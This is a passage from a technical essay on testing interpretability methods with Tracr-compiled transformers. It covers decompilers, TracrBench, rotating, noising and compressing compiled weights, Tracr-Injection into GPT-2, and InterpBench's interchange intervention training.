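This requires many examples, which a compiler can supply. Thurnherr and Riesen wrote a generator that assembles random RASP programs. It starts with the tokens and their positions, then repeatedly picks one of five RASP functions and fills its inputs with existing variables. After a while, it starts discarding each variable once a function has used it, until only one remains, which becomes the output. They threw out programs that failed to compile, took too long or ran into known limitations of Tracr. About 533,000 programs of 5 to 12 lines remained, each paired with its compiled weights.

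The decompiler resembles Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, but takes weights as input instead of sound. It turns each weight matrix into one token by flattening it into a list of numbers, padding the list to a standard length, and adding a label for the matrix's shape, location and role. An encoder processes these tokens, and a decoder generates the program, with four units per line for a function and up to three inputs.

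Thurnherr and Riesen tested the decompiler on 1,000 new programs. They report that it reproduced more than 30 per cent exactly and produced working equivalents for more than 70 per cent, but these figures come from different tests. In the first, the decompiler predicted each unit from the correct beginning of the program. It reproduced about 30 per cent of the programs exactly, but only 41 per cent of its outputs did the same job as the original. In the second, it had to build on its own previous output, as it would in real use. Exact reproductions fell to 26 per cent, while 73 per cent of its programs were equivalent to the originals. Thurnherr and Riesen suggest that a decompiler that sees its own earlier choices can stay consistent with them.

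The 73 per cent is the more useful figure, since different programs can describe the same computation, but it may overstate how well the decompiler works. The test programs came from the same generator as the training programs, and about 5 per cent of a sample of 10,000 programs were exact duplicates of others, so the decompiler may have seen some of the test programs during training. About 60 per cent of the sample behaved the same as at least one other program on 1,000 inputs, and this overlap makes it easier to find an equivalent program.

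Thurnherr and Riesen name the dense, unstructured weights of natural models as one obstacle to using their decompiler in practice. The decompiler also has about 1,000 times as many parameters as the models it reads, so it can't be used on large transformers. Even a correct translation can take a person several minutes to understand.

### A supply of test cases

Results on two short programs are weak evidence about a method, and random programs rarely resemble useful algorithms. *TracrBench* (Thurnherr and Scheurer, 2024) contains 121 RASP programs for recognisable tasks, together with their compiled weights. One of the simpler programs replaces each element of a list with 0 or 1, depending on whether its position is even or odd. Most programs use 3 to 10 RASP functions, but the longest uses 43, and the largest compiled model has 2.7 million parameters.

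Thurnherr and Scheurer asked a version of GPT-4 to write the programs. It got 49 right, and they wrote the others by hand. They compared each program's output with that of an ordinary Python function on 1,000 inputs, then ran the compiled transformer on the same inputs. The second check matters because Tracr does not translate every valid program correctly, and a program can serve as an answer key only if the compiled model does what the program specifies.

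They recommend the collection for testing interpretability methods but not for developing them, because they consider it too small and its weights too unlike trained ones. Testing and development are hard to separate in practice. Researchers who adjust a method's settings until it works on a compiled model, as Bhaskar and colleagues did for list reversal, are already using that model for some development. More recent work has also used other test models, such as InterpBench's semi-synthetic transformers in the 2026 study of AI agents that explain circuits.

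### What a minimum bar assumes

Lindner and colleagues call success on compiled models a minimum bar. This assumes that a method that can interpret trained transformers should also be able to interpret compiled ones, an assumption Thurnherr and Scheurer state explicitly. If it is true, a method that fails on a compiled model will also fail on trained ones, and researchers can reject it with little effort. The assumption holds for a method that works on any transformer, but few methods are that general.

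ACDC's scores show that results on compiled models can mislead researchers choosing an ablation method. Zero ablation scored perfectly on both compiled models, while interchange interventions scored poorly. On the names task in GPT-2, choosing zero ablation over interchange interventions on that basis would have lowered the score from 0.869 to 0.539, close to chance. In GPT-2, zero doesn't necessarily represent the absence of information, as it naturally does in a compiled model.

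The comparison has some weaknesses. Researchers used interchange interventions to find the three trained circuits by hand, which may favour ACDC when it uses them too. Conmy and colleagues also warn that these circuits cannot be fully relied on as the correct ones. On the induction task, where they compared outputs instead of circuits, zero ablation generally gave better results. The compiled models may therefore have indicated the right ablation for some tasks, but the results on them did not show that the best choice could vary.

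A pass also reveals nothing about difficulties that compiled models lack. Conmy and colleagues demonstrated one with a tiny hand-built transformer in which either of two attention heads is enough to produce the output. If *x* and *y* are the outputs of the two heads, each 0 or 1, the model computes

1 − ReLU(1 − *x* − *y*).

When both heads output 1, the result is 1. If ACDC sets *x* to 0, the result is still 1, so ACDC deletes that head's connection. Setting *y* to 0 as well would change the result to 0, so ACDC keeps the second head. It therefore finds only one of the two heads that do the same job. This is a simple version of the backup behaviour in GPT-2. Neither frac_prevs nor list reversal could have exposed the problem, because Tracr computes each variable only once.

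Failures on compiled models can be just as misleading as successes. The equivalence test of Shi and colleagues counts how often a circuit outperforms the full model, which should be about half the time if the two are equivalent. A compiled circuit produces exactly the same output as its model, so the two always tie and the circuit never outperforms the model. Taken literally, the test result would mean that a perfect circuit is not equivalent to its model. Shi and colleagues noticed this and did not run the test on the compiled circuits. In a trained network, ablating everything outside a circuit nearly always shifts the output a little, so exact ties are rare. The test depends on these small shifts, so its failure on a compiled model is no reason to distrust it on GPT-2.

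Researchers therefore need to know why a method failed on a compiled model before they reject it. In the equivalence test, the failure comes from a perfection that natural models do not have. But ACDC with interchange interventions scores low partly because it misses the position signals, which natural transformers also carry. The same problem probably affects results on GPT-2, where it would be harder to notice because the researchers who built the reference circuits used the same kind of intervention.

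## Rotating a compiled model and adding noise to its weights

Some methods may do well on compiled models only because every variable lies on its own axis and every unused weight is exactly zero. A researcher can change both properties with a few lines of code and no training. Rotating the residual stream moves the variables off the axes, and adding small random numbers to the weights removes the zeros.

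### A rotation that changes no output

Lindner and colleagues call rotation a straightforward fix "if obfuscation is needed", but they consider compressing the residual stream into fewer dimensions a more comprehensive one.

A rotation is multiplication by an orthogonal matrix R, whose rows have length 1 and stand at right angles to each other. Its transpose Rᵀ, the same matrix with rows and columns swapped, undoes it. In symbols, RRᵀ = I, where I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector as it was. If the row vector x is the residual stream at one position, the rotated model makes these replacements:

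| Part of the model | Original | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | x | xR |
| Matrix that produces an attention head's match scores | W_QK | RᵀW_QK R |
| Matrix that controls what the head reads and writes | W_OV | RᵀW_OV R |
| Matrix leading into the MLP's neurons | W_1 | RᵀW_1 |
| Matrix leading out of the neurons | W_2 | W_2R |

Every component now undoes the rotation when it reads from the stream and applies it again when it writes. For a query position with vector x and a key position with vector y, the new match score is

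(xR)(RᵀW_QK R)(yR)ᵀ = x(RRᵀ)W_QK(RRᵀ)yᵀ = xW_QK yᵀ,

which is the old score, so the attention weights stay the same. The information that the head takes from y is (yR)(RᵀW_OV R) = (yW_OV)R, the old information rotated. The MLP writes ReLU(xRRᵀW_1)W_2R = ReLU(xW_1)W_2R, again the old output rotated. Since the stream is a sum of such outputs, it equals the old stream times R at every depth. The embedding needs a factor of R at the start, and the final readout needs a factor of Rᵀ. The model then returns the same answers as before, apart from rounding errors.

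At the last position of the input bos, x, a, c, x, two dimensions of the stream in frac_prevs hold the variables is_x and frac_prevs, with values 1 and 1/2. A rotation by 45 degrees moves the direction of is_x from (1, 0) to (0.71, 0.71) and that of frac_prevs from (0, 1) to (−0.71, 0.71). The stream changes from (1, 0.5) to (0.35, 1.06), and neither number is the value of a variable any more. The dot product of the stream with the new direction of is_x, (0.71, 0.71), still gives the correct value, 1.

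The derivation depends on Tracr's omission of layer normalisation, which subtracts a mean that depends on the choice of axes. Normalising (1, 0.5) gives (1, −1), which the rotation turns into (1.41, 0). Rotating first and then normalising gives (−1, 1), so a later component would receive a different input. Many recent language models use a simpler normalisation that only divides by the root mean square of the entries. A rotation preserves that quantity, so the argument still works for these models once any learned scaling factors are merged into the neighbouring matrices.

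### What a reader of the weights can still find

The rotation fills in the zeros. In the two-dimensional example, the matrix that carries is_x to frac_prevs changes as follows:

| | Original | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| First row | 0, 1 | −1/2, 1/2 |
| Second row | 0, 0 | −1/2, 1/2 |

In the full model, a random rotation turns the single nonzero entry of this matrix into 196 nonzero entries. The matrix would therefore look much more realistic if we measured realism by counting zeros.

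However, the two rows of the rotated matrix are identical. The matrix still has rank one, so it is the product of one column and one row. The column points in the direction of is_x and the row in the direction of frac_prevs. A singular value decomposition, a standard way to split a matrix into such products, recovers both directions from the weights alone, up to their sign. The head's other matrix, W_QK, keeps its rank of six, with five for the positions and one for the bos marker. For this matrix, the decomposition would reveal the space that the positions occupy but not which direction belongs to which position.

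The rotation does not change the MLP neurons. Their inputs have the same values as before, so a neuron that had one meaning still has it. A second rotation inside the MLP could not mix the neurons without altering the result, because the ReLU acts on each neuron separately. Neurons can only be reordered or rescaled if the result is to stay the same.

Rotation therefore affects only some interpretability tools. A search such as ACDC, which ablates the connections between whole heads and MLPs, would return the same circuit, because a zero vector stays zero after rotation and an average or a value from a source input rotates with everything else. But a search through single dimensions of the residual stream would find a little of almost every variable in each dimension. Thurnherr and Riesen's decompiler reads the entries of the weight matrices directly and relies on what they call their "simple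 form", so it would probably fail on rotated models unless its training included them.

After the rotation, the program still describes the computation exactly, and anyone who keeps R can look up each variable's direction in the rows of R. The model's axes now mix variables, as a trained network's do. It still has no superposition, because the directions are as perpendicular as before and there is one dimension for every value the program stores.

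### How little noise it takes to spoil an average

Noise does change what the model computes. The figures that follow are calculations for the attention head in frac_prevs, not experimental results.

In that head, selected positions receive a score of 100, the bos marker 50 and all other positions 0. Suppose a researcher adds independent, normally distributed noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5 to each of the 196 entries of W_QK. That standard deviation is half a per cent of the largest entries.

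At the token "a" in the input bos, x, a, c, x, the head should attend equally to "x" and "a" and output 1/2. Each score is the sum of the entries of W_QK that pair an active dimension of the query with an active dimension of the key. The query's active dimensions are its token, its position and the constant. Each key has the same three kinds of active dimension, and the key for "x" also has is_x, which the first MLP has already written. The constant adds the same noise to both scores, so it cancels in the difference. That leaves three dimensions of the key for "x" and two of the key for "a", each paired with three dimensions of the query, for a total of 15 noisy entries. The difference between the two scores therefore has a standard deviation of 0.5 × √15, or about 1.9.

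The softmax turns a gap of 1.9 into a ratio of *e*^1.9, or about 7 to 1, so the even split becomes 87:13 and the output is 0.87 or 0.13 instead of 0.5. A gap of this size is not unusual. In half of all random draws the output would be wrong by more than 0.28, and in only about 8 per cent would it be within 0.05 of the right answer.

The positions that the program excludes remain excluded. The bos marker's attention score is 50 below those of the selected positions, nearly 30 times the standard deviation of the noise in that gap, and the later tokens' scores are 100 below. The noise would have to be about ten times as strong before the bos marker had a realistic chance of scoring as high as the selected positions. The average is far more sensitive to noise. To keep its typical error near 0.01, the noise in each entry could be only about 0.01, a ten-thousandth of the largest entries.

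Tracr's factor of 100 puts the scores of selected positions far above the others, but a head that averages over several positions also needs their scores to be exactly equal, and nothing keeps them equal when noise is added. A head that selects a single position needs no ties. The last head in Lindner and colleagues' sorting program fetches the one number that belongs at each place, so noise of 0.5 in its scores would do no harm.

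The sorting program is more sensitive to noise at an earlier step, where it counts how many positions a selector picks. Tracr does this by having a head attend equally to those positions and the bos marker. With three selected positions, the marker receives 1/4 of the attention, and an MLP converts this share back into the number 3. If noise raises the marker's score by 0.1 relative to the others, the share becomes 0.27, which corresponds to a count of 2.7, and the MLP still rounds this to 3. If noise raises the score by 1, the share becomes 0.48 and the MLP returns 1. The rounding removes small errors completely, but larger ones produce a wrong count, which sends a number to the wrong place. The output of frac_prevs is not rounded, so every error in it reaches the answer.

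The effect of a given noise level also depends on the scale of the weights and on which matrix the noise is added to. The useful entry in the matrix W_OV of frac_prevs is 1, not 100. At the first "x", the head attends only to that token and should write 1. With noise of 0.5 in W_OV, it would write 1 plus an error with a standard deviation of 1. Adding noise to the smaller matrices that Tracr multiplies to obtain W_QK would have a different effect, because the entries of one matrix would magnify the errors in the other.

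Adding noise also makes the original program a less accurate description of the model. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the head computes a weighted fraction of "x" tokens instead of the plain fraction, with weights that depend on the tokens and their positions. These errors are fixed once the researcher has drawn the noise, so they are part of the model's algorithm. A benchmark that used the original program as its answer key would therefore penalize an interpretability method for correctly reporting the uneven weights.

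### Why random noise is a poor stand-in for superposition

Interference from superposition follows a pattern. When three features share a plane, for example, a reading of one is wrong only when another is active. Training can therefore place overlaps where they rarely matter. In a compressed version of frac_prevs, Lindner and colleagues found that the positions, which never occur together, shared dimensions, while is_x and frac_prevs mostly kept their own. Random noise disturbs is_x as much as it disturbs the unused entry for the token "b". Random noise is also unfiltered, whereas in the small language model that Turner and colleagues studied, training had already removed the most harmful stray weights.

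Random noise is also easier to remove. In the unrotated W_QK, every entry is close to 0, 50 or 100, so rounding to the nearest multiple of 50 restores the original matrix. Rounding no longer works after a rotation, but the program's part of the matrix can still be distinguished from the noise by its singular values, which measure the strength of the separate products in the decomposition. The program's six singular values are all 50 or more, while those of the noise are typically below 4. The noise can be added before or after the rotation with the same result, because independent normal noise has the same distribution along any set of perpendicular axes. No comparable clean-up exists for three features in two dimensions, because different combinations of features can produce the same vector.

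### Studies that disturb compiled weights

A limited search found no published study that adds noise to compiled weights, runs the resulting models and measures how well interpretability methods perform on them. The nearest work is on translating weights back into programs, such as *Towards Meta-Models for Automated Interpretability* by Langosco and colleagues (2023). According to Bau Lab's *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability*, that paper uses networks that take other networks' weights as input, both to generate RASP code from Tracr models and to detect trojans (hidden behaviours that an attacker has planted) in image models.

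Baker (2023), in *Inverse Tracr*, a Cambridge master's thesis that Langosco co-supervised, did add noise to compiled weights, but he did so because his decompiler was memorising the roughly 900,000 compiled programs it had trained on. The noise in the weights the decompiler received was normal, with a standard deviation 0.4 times that of the input data. Baker also raised the share of inputs that he randomly hid during training from 5 to 30 per cent. Together, the two changes reduced the memorising but did not make the decompiler significantly more accurate. Its best version correctly predicted 73 per cent of the units in a program but only 0.4 per cent of whole programs.

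Baker does not report testing whether the noisy transformers still worked, and they probably did not. In the W_QK of frac_prevs, noise of 0.4 times the standard deviation of the entries would be about 11 per entry. The bos marker would then outscore a given selected position roughly 9 per cent of the time, so even the selection would be unreliable. This estimate is rough because Baker scaled his noise to the input data as a whole.

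In a second experiment in the thesis, Baker tested whether training could remove noise. He placed a square matrix between the residual stream and the components of Lindner and colleagues' sorting model, so that the components read through the matrix and wrote through its transpose. He set the matrix to the identity plus noise, then trained it to make the components' outputs match those of the original model. This should have been an easy problem, but some of the noise remained. Baker attributes this to the sparse inputs, which activate only a small part of the model at a time and so leave most of the matrix without a training signal. When he replaced the one-hot inputs with random vectors, the matrix converged to the identity.

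Baker describes the identity as the best possible solution, but by the derivation above any rotation would do equally well. A matrix that looks noisy could therefore be a harmless rotation. Baker also plotted the matrix multiplied by its transpose, which for a rotation would be a clean identity matrix. This product was noisy too, so his matrix was not a rotation.

The thesis also compares decompilers on less tidy models. Accuracy on individual units fell from 73 per cent for compiled models to 66 per cent for compressed ones and 60 per cent for transformers that Baker trained from scratch to imitate compiled models layer by layer. He calls this last group natural, although training them to imitate compiled models makes them semi-synthetic. The decline is consistent with tidy weights being easier to decompile, but the amount of training data also fell, from about 900,000 programs to 150,000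 and then 71,000. The decompilers for the other two groups also had about half as many parameters as the one for compiled models, so it is unclear how much of the decline comes from the weights themselves.

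## Compressing a compiled model's residual stream

After a rotation, each value in a compiled model still has its own direction, perpendicular to the others. Compression removes dimensions, so some values have to overlap or disappear. Lindner and colleagues compressed two of their compiled programs to make them more efficient and more like trained networks. They also wanted to study superposition in transformers that carry out several steps in a row, because earlier work had covered only one- or two-layer networks doing very simple tasks.

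### One matrix for the whole model

The compiled model's residual stream has D dimensions, and the compressed model's has a smaller number, d. When a component writes to the stream, a matrix W with D rows and d columns reduces its output from D numbers to d. When a component reads from the stream, the transpose Wᵀ expands the d numbers back to D. The embedding, every layer and the final readout use the same W. Training adjusts only W and keeps the compiled weights frozen.

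Row i of W is feature i's direction in the smaller stream. If the row vector v holds the D values written so far, the compressed stream is vW, and a component that reads from it receives vWWᵀ. The matrix WWᵀ therefore shows how compression distorts each reading. Its entry in row i and column j is the dot product of the directions of features i and j. The diagonal entries are the directions' squared lengths, and the others measure overlap between different features' directions. If d equals D, W can be a rotation, which makes WWᵀ the identity matrix. If d is smaller than D, WWᵀ has rank at most d, so it can't be the identity.

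For the three features that share a plane, 120 degrees apart, W has three rows and two columns. WWᵀ has 1s on its diagonal, and its other entries, all −1/2, are the interference between the features. Lindner and colleagues label their plot of these overlaps WᵀW, which would be correct if W had d rows and D columns, as in the toy models of Elhage and colleagues. In their text, however, W has D rows and d columns, so WᵀW does not compare features. For the three features above, it is a two-by-two matrix with 3/2 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, which does not show their interference.

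Training minimises the sum of two losses:

- The output loss compares the final outputs of the compressed and the original model. It is the squared error for numerical outputs and the cross-entropy, a standard measure of error in predicted probabilities, for categories.
- The layer loss adds up the squared differences between the two models' outputs at every layer. Its purpose is to keep the compressed model on the original route to the answer.

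Both losses have equal weight, and Lindner and colleagues report similar results with other weightings. They trained W with AdamW, a common form of gradient descent, for 300,000 steps with 256 inputs per step. The learning rate fell from 0.001 to 0.000001 over the first half of training. Each run took one to four hours on two processor cores.

Training a separate matrix for each layer, or allowing other weights to change, would have given training more freedom and perhaps a more realistic result, but it would also have made it easier for the model to deviate from its program.

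### What survives in the counting model

Lindner and colleagues reduced the 14 dimensions of frac_prevs to six without hurting its performance. With fewer than six, the errors grew.

To see what W had learned, they examined a version with eight dimensions:

| Features | Place in the compressed stream |
|---|---|
| The input token "x", is_x and frac_prevs | mostly separate dimensions |
| The input tokens "a", "b" and "c" | dropped |
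| The five positions | overlapping directions |

The task never requires the model to distinguish "a" from "b" or "c", so dropping them does not hurt performance. The positions can overlap with little effect on performance because no two of them occur together, which fits the toy models of Elhage and colleagues.

Principal component analysis (PCA), a standard way of shortening vectors, did not separate useful features from useless ones in this way. PCA keeps the directions in which the data vary most, regardless of how the model uses them. In random four-letter sequences where "a", "b", "c" and "x" are equally common, the entry for "a", which the task ignores, has a variance of about 0.19, while frac_prevs, the task's answer, has a variance of about 0.10. Selecting by variance alone would therefore favour the entry for "a" over the answer. Lindner and colleagues' training does better because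 the output loss rises when W loses the answer.

In the compressed model, the directions of is_x and the input token "x" also partly overlap. The two features carry the same information, although is_x appears only after the first MLP. Suppose their directions have a dot product of 0.3, and the squared length of the is_x direction is 0.7. At an "x", the attention head that reads is_x receives 0.7 from is_x itself and 0.3 from the token, which add up to 1. At any other letter both contributions are 0, so the reading is still correct. If is_x overlapped with "a" instead, the head would receive a false 0.3 at every "a". Lindner and colleagues think earlier work on superposition had not covered this sharing between related variables.

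### A sorting model with a different code

The second program, sort_unique, is the sorting program from the discussion of noise. Its first attention head and MLP compute a count and store it as target_pos, the place where each number belongs, and its second head then moves the numbers. The compiled model has 25 dimensions, and six of them hold target_pos as a one-hot encoding.

Lindner and colleagues checked whether the compressed model still sorted in the same way as the original by calculating the cosine similarity between the two models' outputs at each layer. This measure is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. The average stayed at about 0.8, even though the compressed model's accuracy was close to 100 per cent.

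They traced the mismatch to target_pos. The compiled model has a separate dimension for each possible position, but the compressed model seems to store the position as a single number along one dimension. The layer loss penalises this change, but evidently not enough to prevent it.

But storing target_pos as a single number cannot fully explain how the model sorts. For each place in the sorted list, the second head must attend to the one number whose target_pos matches. An attention score depends linearly on the vector at the position being scored. If target_pos were a single number and the head could read nothing else there, the highest score would always go to the smallest or largest target, never to one in the middle. Since the model sorts correctly, the head must also use something else that differs between the numbers. The first head's raw output and the numbers themselves are candidates,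 because the program leaves both in the stream.

Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that after compression, the compiler's labels are no longer an exact ground truth for testing interpretability tools. For example, the compiler says the dimension called target_pos:3 is 1 when a number belongs at place 3 and 0 otherwise. A tool that found a single quantity growing with the target place would contradict that label but describe the compressed model more accurately. The compiler's account may still be right at a coarser level, with the first head and MLP still doing the counting and the second head still moving the numbers. Cosine similarity can't confirm this, because a harmless change in encoding lowers it just as a change in algorithm does.

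Lindner and colleagues call the result a setback for adding compression to the compiler, but also an opportunity. Neural networks regularly solve algorithmic tasks in ways that surprise researchers, and the differences between a compressed model and its program may show how networks naturally represent certain computations, without researchers having to reverse-engineer an entire model. That is a good reason to study compressed models, but it doesn't help someone who needs an answer key to grade a tool. An answer key should make it unnecessary to inspect the model's activations, which is how Lindner and colleagues discovered the new encoding.

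### What the frozen weights preserve

Gupta and colleagues object that linear compression leaves the structure of a Tracr model unchanged, and that components that are completely zero remain in it. The first attention layer of frac_prevs, for example, writes a vector of zeros. Multiplying this vector by W gives zeros again for any d, so a circuit search can still discard the layer without risk of error.

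Because the compiled weights stay frozen, compression also preserves:

- the number and order of the layers, attention heads and MLP neurons
- the match between instructions and components, with each variable computed only once and no backup
- the lookup tables in the MLPs
- the factor of 100 that sharpens the attention scores
- the absence of layer normalisation.

After compression to eight dimensions, the matrix that carries is_x to frac_prevs becomes WᵀW_OV W, whose 64 entries are usually all nonzero. But the matrix still has rank one, so a singular value decomposition recovers the directions of is_x and frac_prevs, as it does after a rotation.

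Gupta and colleagues' objection applies less well to the connections between components. In the original frac_prevs model, the first MLP has no direct effect on the final readout, because the MLP writes only the variable is_x and the readout uses only the variable frac_prevs. If the directions of these variables overlap after compression, is_x slightly affects the output. Ablating the connection would then have a small effect instead of none, and a method such as ACDC would need a sensible threshold to decide whether the connection belongs to the circuit. This is closer to GPT-2, where the effects of components inside and outside the circuit differ only in degree.

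Gupta and colleagues avoid the fixed structure by training new transformers to follow the compiled circuits. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) draws the same contrast between these transformers and linear compression, but reports their greater realism only as a claim.

### Compression without superposition

A model can be compressed into fewer dimensions without superposition if it had more than it needed. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Superposition as Lossy Compression* on compiled models for reversing and sorting short sequences. They followed Lindner and colleagues' method but added a ReLU after the expansion to cut small false readings to zero.

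To measure superposition, they trained sparse autoencoders on the compressed models' activations. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a long list of features and rewrites each activation vector as a combination of a few of them. Bereska and colleagues calculated each feature's share of the total activity, pᵢ, and from these shares the number of effective features:

F = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ).

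Four equally active features give F = 4. If one feature accounts for half the activity and two others for a quarter each, F is about 2.8. The measure of superposition is F divided by the number of dimensions. A value above 1 means the model represents more effective features than it has dimensions.

The compiled model for reversal has 45 dimensions but only about 12 effective features, and the sorting model has about 10 effective features. Transformers that Bereska and colleagues trained from scratch with matching architectures had the same effective feature counts. Most of the compiled stream is therefore unused capacity, and compression initially removes only that.

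As the stream shrank, the ratio rose towards 1 and then stopped. Further compression reduced the number of effective features along with the dimensions, and eventually the models failed at their tasks. Bereska and colleagues had hoped to produce models with different, controlled amounts of superposition, but no model exceeded a ratio of 1. The autoencoders could represent up to 100 features, so their capacity does not explain the limit.

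Bereska and colleagues suggest that these tasks lack the sparsity that superposition requires, because operations on sequences use their features on every input. This may be only part of the explanation, since with five possible tokens, each value in a one-hot encoding is absent about 80 per cent of the time, and Elhage and colleagues' toy networks represented four features in two dimensions at that level of sparsity. The training objective may also have contributed. Bereska and colleagues gave the layer loss 100 times the weight of the output loss, which favours a W that reproduces all the activations, including those the task doesn't need.

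Their result does not directly contradict the overlapping positions in frac_prevs, because the programs and the measurements differ. Lindner and colleagues looked at overlaps between the compiler's labelled features, some of which are unused or duplicate others. Bereska and colleagues counted the features an autoencoder found, without using the labels.

The compressed models showed no superposition by this measure, whereas a trained language model showed a great deal. For one MLP layer of Pythia-70M, whose output has 512 dimensions, Bereska and colleagues report 5,600 effective features in one part of their paper and about 10,000 in another, or roughly 11 to 20 times the number of dimensions. They warn that such counts depend on the autoencoder and are best used to compare networks under identical settings, and the settings here differed.

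### A missing test for sparse autoencoders

Lindner and colleagues proposed using compressed models to test whether a method can undo superposition and recover the original features. Sparse autoencoders are the obvious method to test, but no published study appears to have compressed a compiled model and scored an autoencoder against the compiler's labels. Bereska and colleagues come closest, but they count features without identifying them. Baker's thesis used compressed models to train a decompiler to predict the models' programs.

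*Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) reports perfect scores on Tracr models, but the models were uncompressed. Its method also identifies attention heads instead of features, by training an autoencoder on the heads' outputs and selecting the heads whose activity forms patterns that occur only when the model performs the task. The autoencoders worked best when they had fewer dimensions than their input, so they were not separating features packed into too few dimensions.

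The missing test might penalize an autoencoder for a correct result. In a compressed sorting model, for example, the autoencoder might find the numerical code for target_pos but lose points because the compiler's label describes a one-hot encoding. Before running the test, researchers would have to determine which labels still hold, for instance by using only models whose layer outputs stay close to those of the original model.

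### Copying a compiled stream into GPT-2

Layer-by-layer matching can also work in the opposite direction, by fitting a compiled model's small stream into a trained model's much larger one. In *Tracr-Injection*, Vergara-Browne and Soto (2025) did this with GPT-2-large, whose stream has 1,280 dimensions. They fine-tuned GPT-2 together with a linear map trained to recover the compiled model's stream from GPT-2's at each compiled layer. A second loss rewarded correct answers, and a third kept the model's predictions on ordinary text close to those of the original. During training, they also replaced everything outside the mapped subspace with activations from another input, to make the model rely on the program's variables.

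The three injected programs check whether each type of bracket is balanced, count "x" characters and add two numbers. Accuracy was 99.9, 99.2 and 95.0 per cent respectively, and the model's performance on unrelated text barely changed. Adding noise to the mapped subspace did much more damage than adding it in random directions, so the model was using the injected variables.

Compared with a compiled model, this host is far more realistic. It keeps GPT-2's size, its layer normalisation and its many other abilities. But the program is a less reliable answer key, as the tests on unfamiliar inputs revealed:

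| Test | Accuracy after injection | Accuracy after ordinary fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Brackets, three times the length | 98.5% | 88.6% |
| Counting, three times the length | 2.8% | 3.5% |
| Counting, inputs containing only "x" | 21.9% | 33.3% |
| Adding four-digit numbers | 0.9% | 6.6% |

The bracket program generalised well, but the other two did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on these tests. The compiled programs cannot handle some of the inputs, so failure on those would be expected. Failure on inputs containing only "x" is harder to explain this way, because a program that counts "x" characters needs no other letter. Vergara-Browne and Soto conclude that the model does not seem to represent the same variables on inputs very different from its training data.

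## Training a network to follow a compiled circuit

Vergara-Browne and Soto fitted a compiled model into an existing network. InterpBench, a collection of semi-synthetic transformers that Gupta and colleagues published in 2024 and revised in October 2025, instead trains new networks from random weights. The compiled model supplies only the circuit that the new network has to follow. Gradient descent sets every weight, so nothing forces most of them to be zero or gives each variable its own axis.

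### Matching responses instead of activations

Comparing activations could not show whether the compressed sorting model had changed its algorithm or only its encoding. Interchange intervention training (IIT) avoids this problem by comparing only outputs. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2021) introduced IIT to build known structure into networks for vision, navigation and language tasks.

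IIT uses a high-level model with a known algorithm and a low-level model, which is the network in training. The researcher decides in advance which part of the low-level model should do the job of each high-level variable. During training, both models undergo matching interchange interventions, and their outputs should agree.

Let IntInv(M, b, s, V) be the output of model M on base input b when component V has its activation from source input s. If H is the high-level model, L the low-level model and Π(V) the part of L that corresponds to V, the IIT loss is

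Σ Loss( IntInv(H, b, s, V), IntInv(L, b, s, Π(V)) ),

where the sum runs over pairs of inputs b and s. Loss is a measure of error such as the squared error or the cross-entropy. Training changes only the weights of L.

This asks for more than correct answers, as a tiny network in Geiger and colleagues' paper shows. It receives two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should answer "true" only if both are 1. Its two hidden units compute

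h₁ = 0.45x₁ + 0.05x₂ and h₂ = 0.05x₁ + 0.5x₂,

and it answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1. The network is right on all four possible inputs. The high-level model has one variable for "the first input is 1" and another for "the second input is 1", which correspond to h₁ and h₂. Now take (0, 1) as the base and (1, 0) as the source, and swap the first variable. The high-level model combines a true first variable with a true second one and answers "true". The network combines h₁ = 0.45 with h₂ = 0.5, gets 0.95 and answers "false". No ordinary input produces this pair of values, so ordinary training would never have corrected the mistake.

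Swapping either of two variables across 16 ordered pairs of inputs gives 32 possible interventions. The network disagrees with the high-level model on six of them, so its interchange intervention accuracy, the share of interventions on which the outputs agree, is 81.25 per cent. One step of IIT raised it to 100 per cent.

In InterpBench, the high-level model is a compiled Tracr model, and its variables are whole attention heads and MLPs. Gupta and colleagues map each MLP to the MLP in the same layer of the new network, and each attention head to a randomly chosen head in the same layer.

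One of their programs, frac_prevs, computes the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". Suppose the base input is x, a, c, x and the source input is a, x, x, x. At the last position, the right answers are 1/2 and 3/4. If the first MLP's output on the base is replaced with its output on the source, the compiled model's head averages 0, 1, 1, 1 and the answer becomes 3/4. The new network must also output 3/4 after the same replacement, but its first MLP can encode the presence of an "x" in any way.

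That freedom also limits what we can conclude from the loss. In frac_prevs, the whole answer passes first through the MLP and then through the head, so swapping in either component's output from the source input gives the source's answer. A network that passes both tests must route the information through both components, but the tests don't determine how the activations encode it. The compiled circuit is therefore a reliable guide to where the computation happens, but a less reliable one to what the activations look like.

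### Two stray components that cancel out

IIT swaps only components that correspond to part of the program, and a transformer usually has others. Gupta and colleagues show why this is a danger, using a high-level model that computes 3x + 2 and a network with three nodes whose outputs are added together. The mapped node computes 3x + 2, and the two unmapped nodes add x and −x. The table shows what happens for x = 2 when some of the nodes take their values from the source input 5.

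| Nodes swapped | Mapped node | First unmapped node | Second unmapped node | Output | Desired output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 2 | −2 | 8 | 8 |
| Mapped node | 17 | 2 | −2 | 17 | 17 |
| First unmapped node | 8 | 5 | −2 | 11 | 8 |
| Second unmapped node | 8 | 2 | −5 | 5 | 8 |

IIT tests only the first two rows, and both give the expected output. Because x and −x always cancel, this holds for every base and source, so the IIT loss is exactly zero. Yet both unmapped nodes carry information about the input and affect the output. Ablating the first unmapped node changes the answer from 8 to 11, so a circuit search that did this would include the node in the circuit, which would be wrong according to the answer key.

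The example bears on a proof by Geiger and colleagues that when the IIT loss is zero, the high-level model is a causal abstraction of the network, meaning that matching interventions have matching effects in both. In a later account of the project, Gupta accepts the proof under its own definition of abstraction, which covers only the mapped parts. He disputes the further claim that this meets Beckers and Halpern's stricter definition, which also covers interventions elsewhere in the network. His page includes a formal counterexample, which the language model Claude wrote at his request. In it, the IIT loss is zero, but changing one unmapped unit reverses the network's output.

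In practice, too, components outside the circuit often had large effects on the output when Gupta and colleagues trained networks on Tracr programs with IIT alone.

### Penalising the rest of the network

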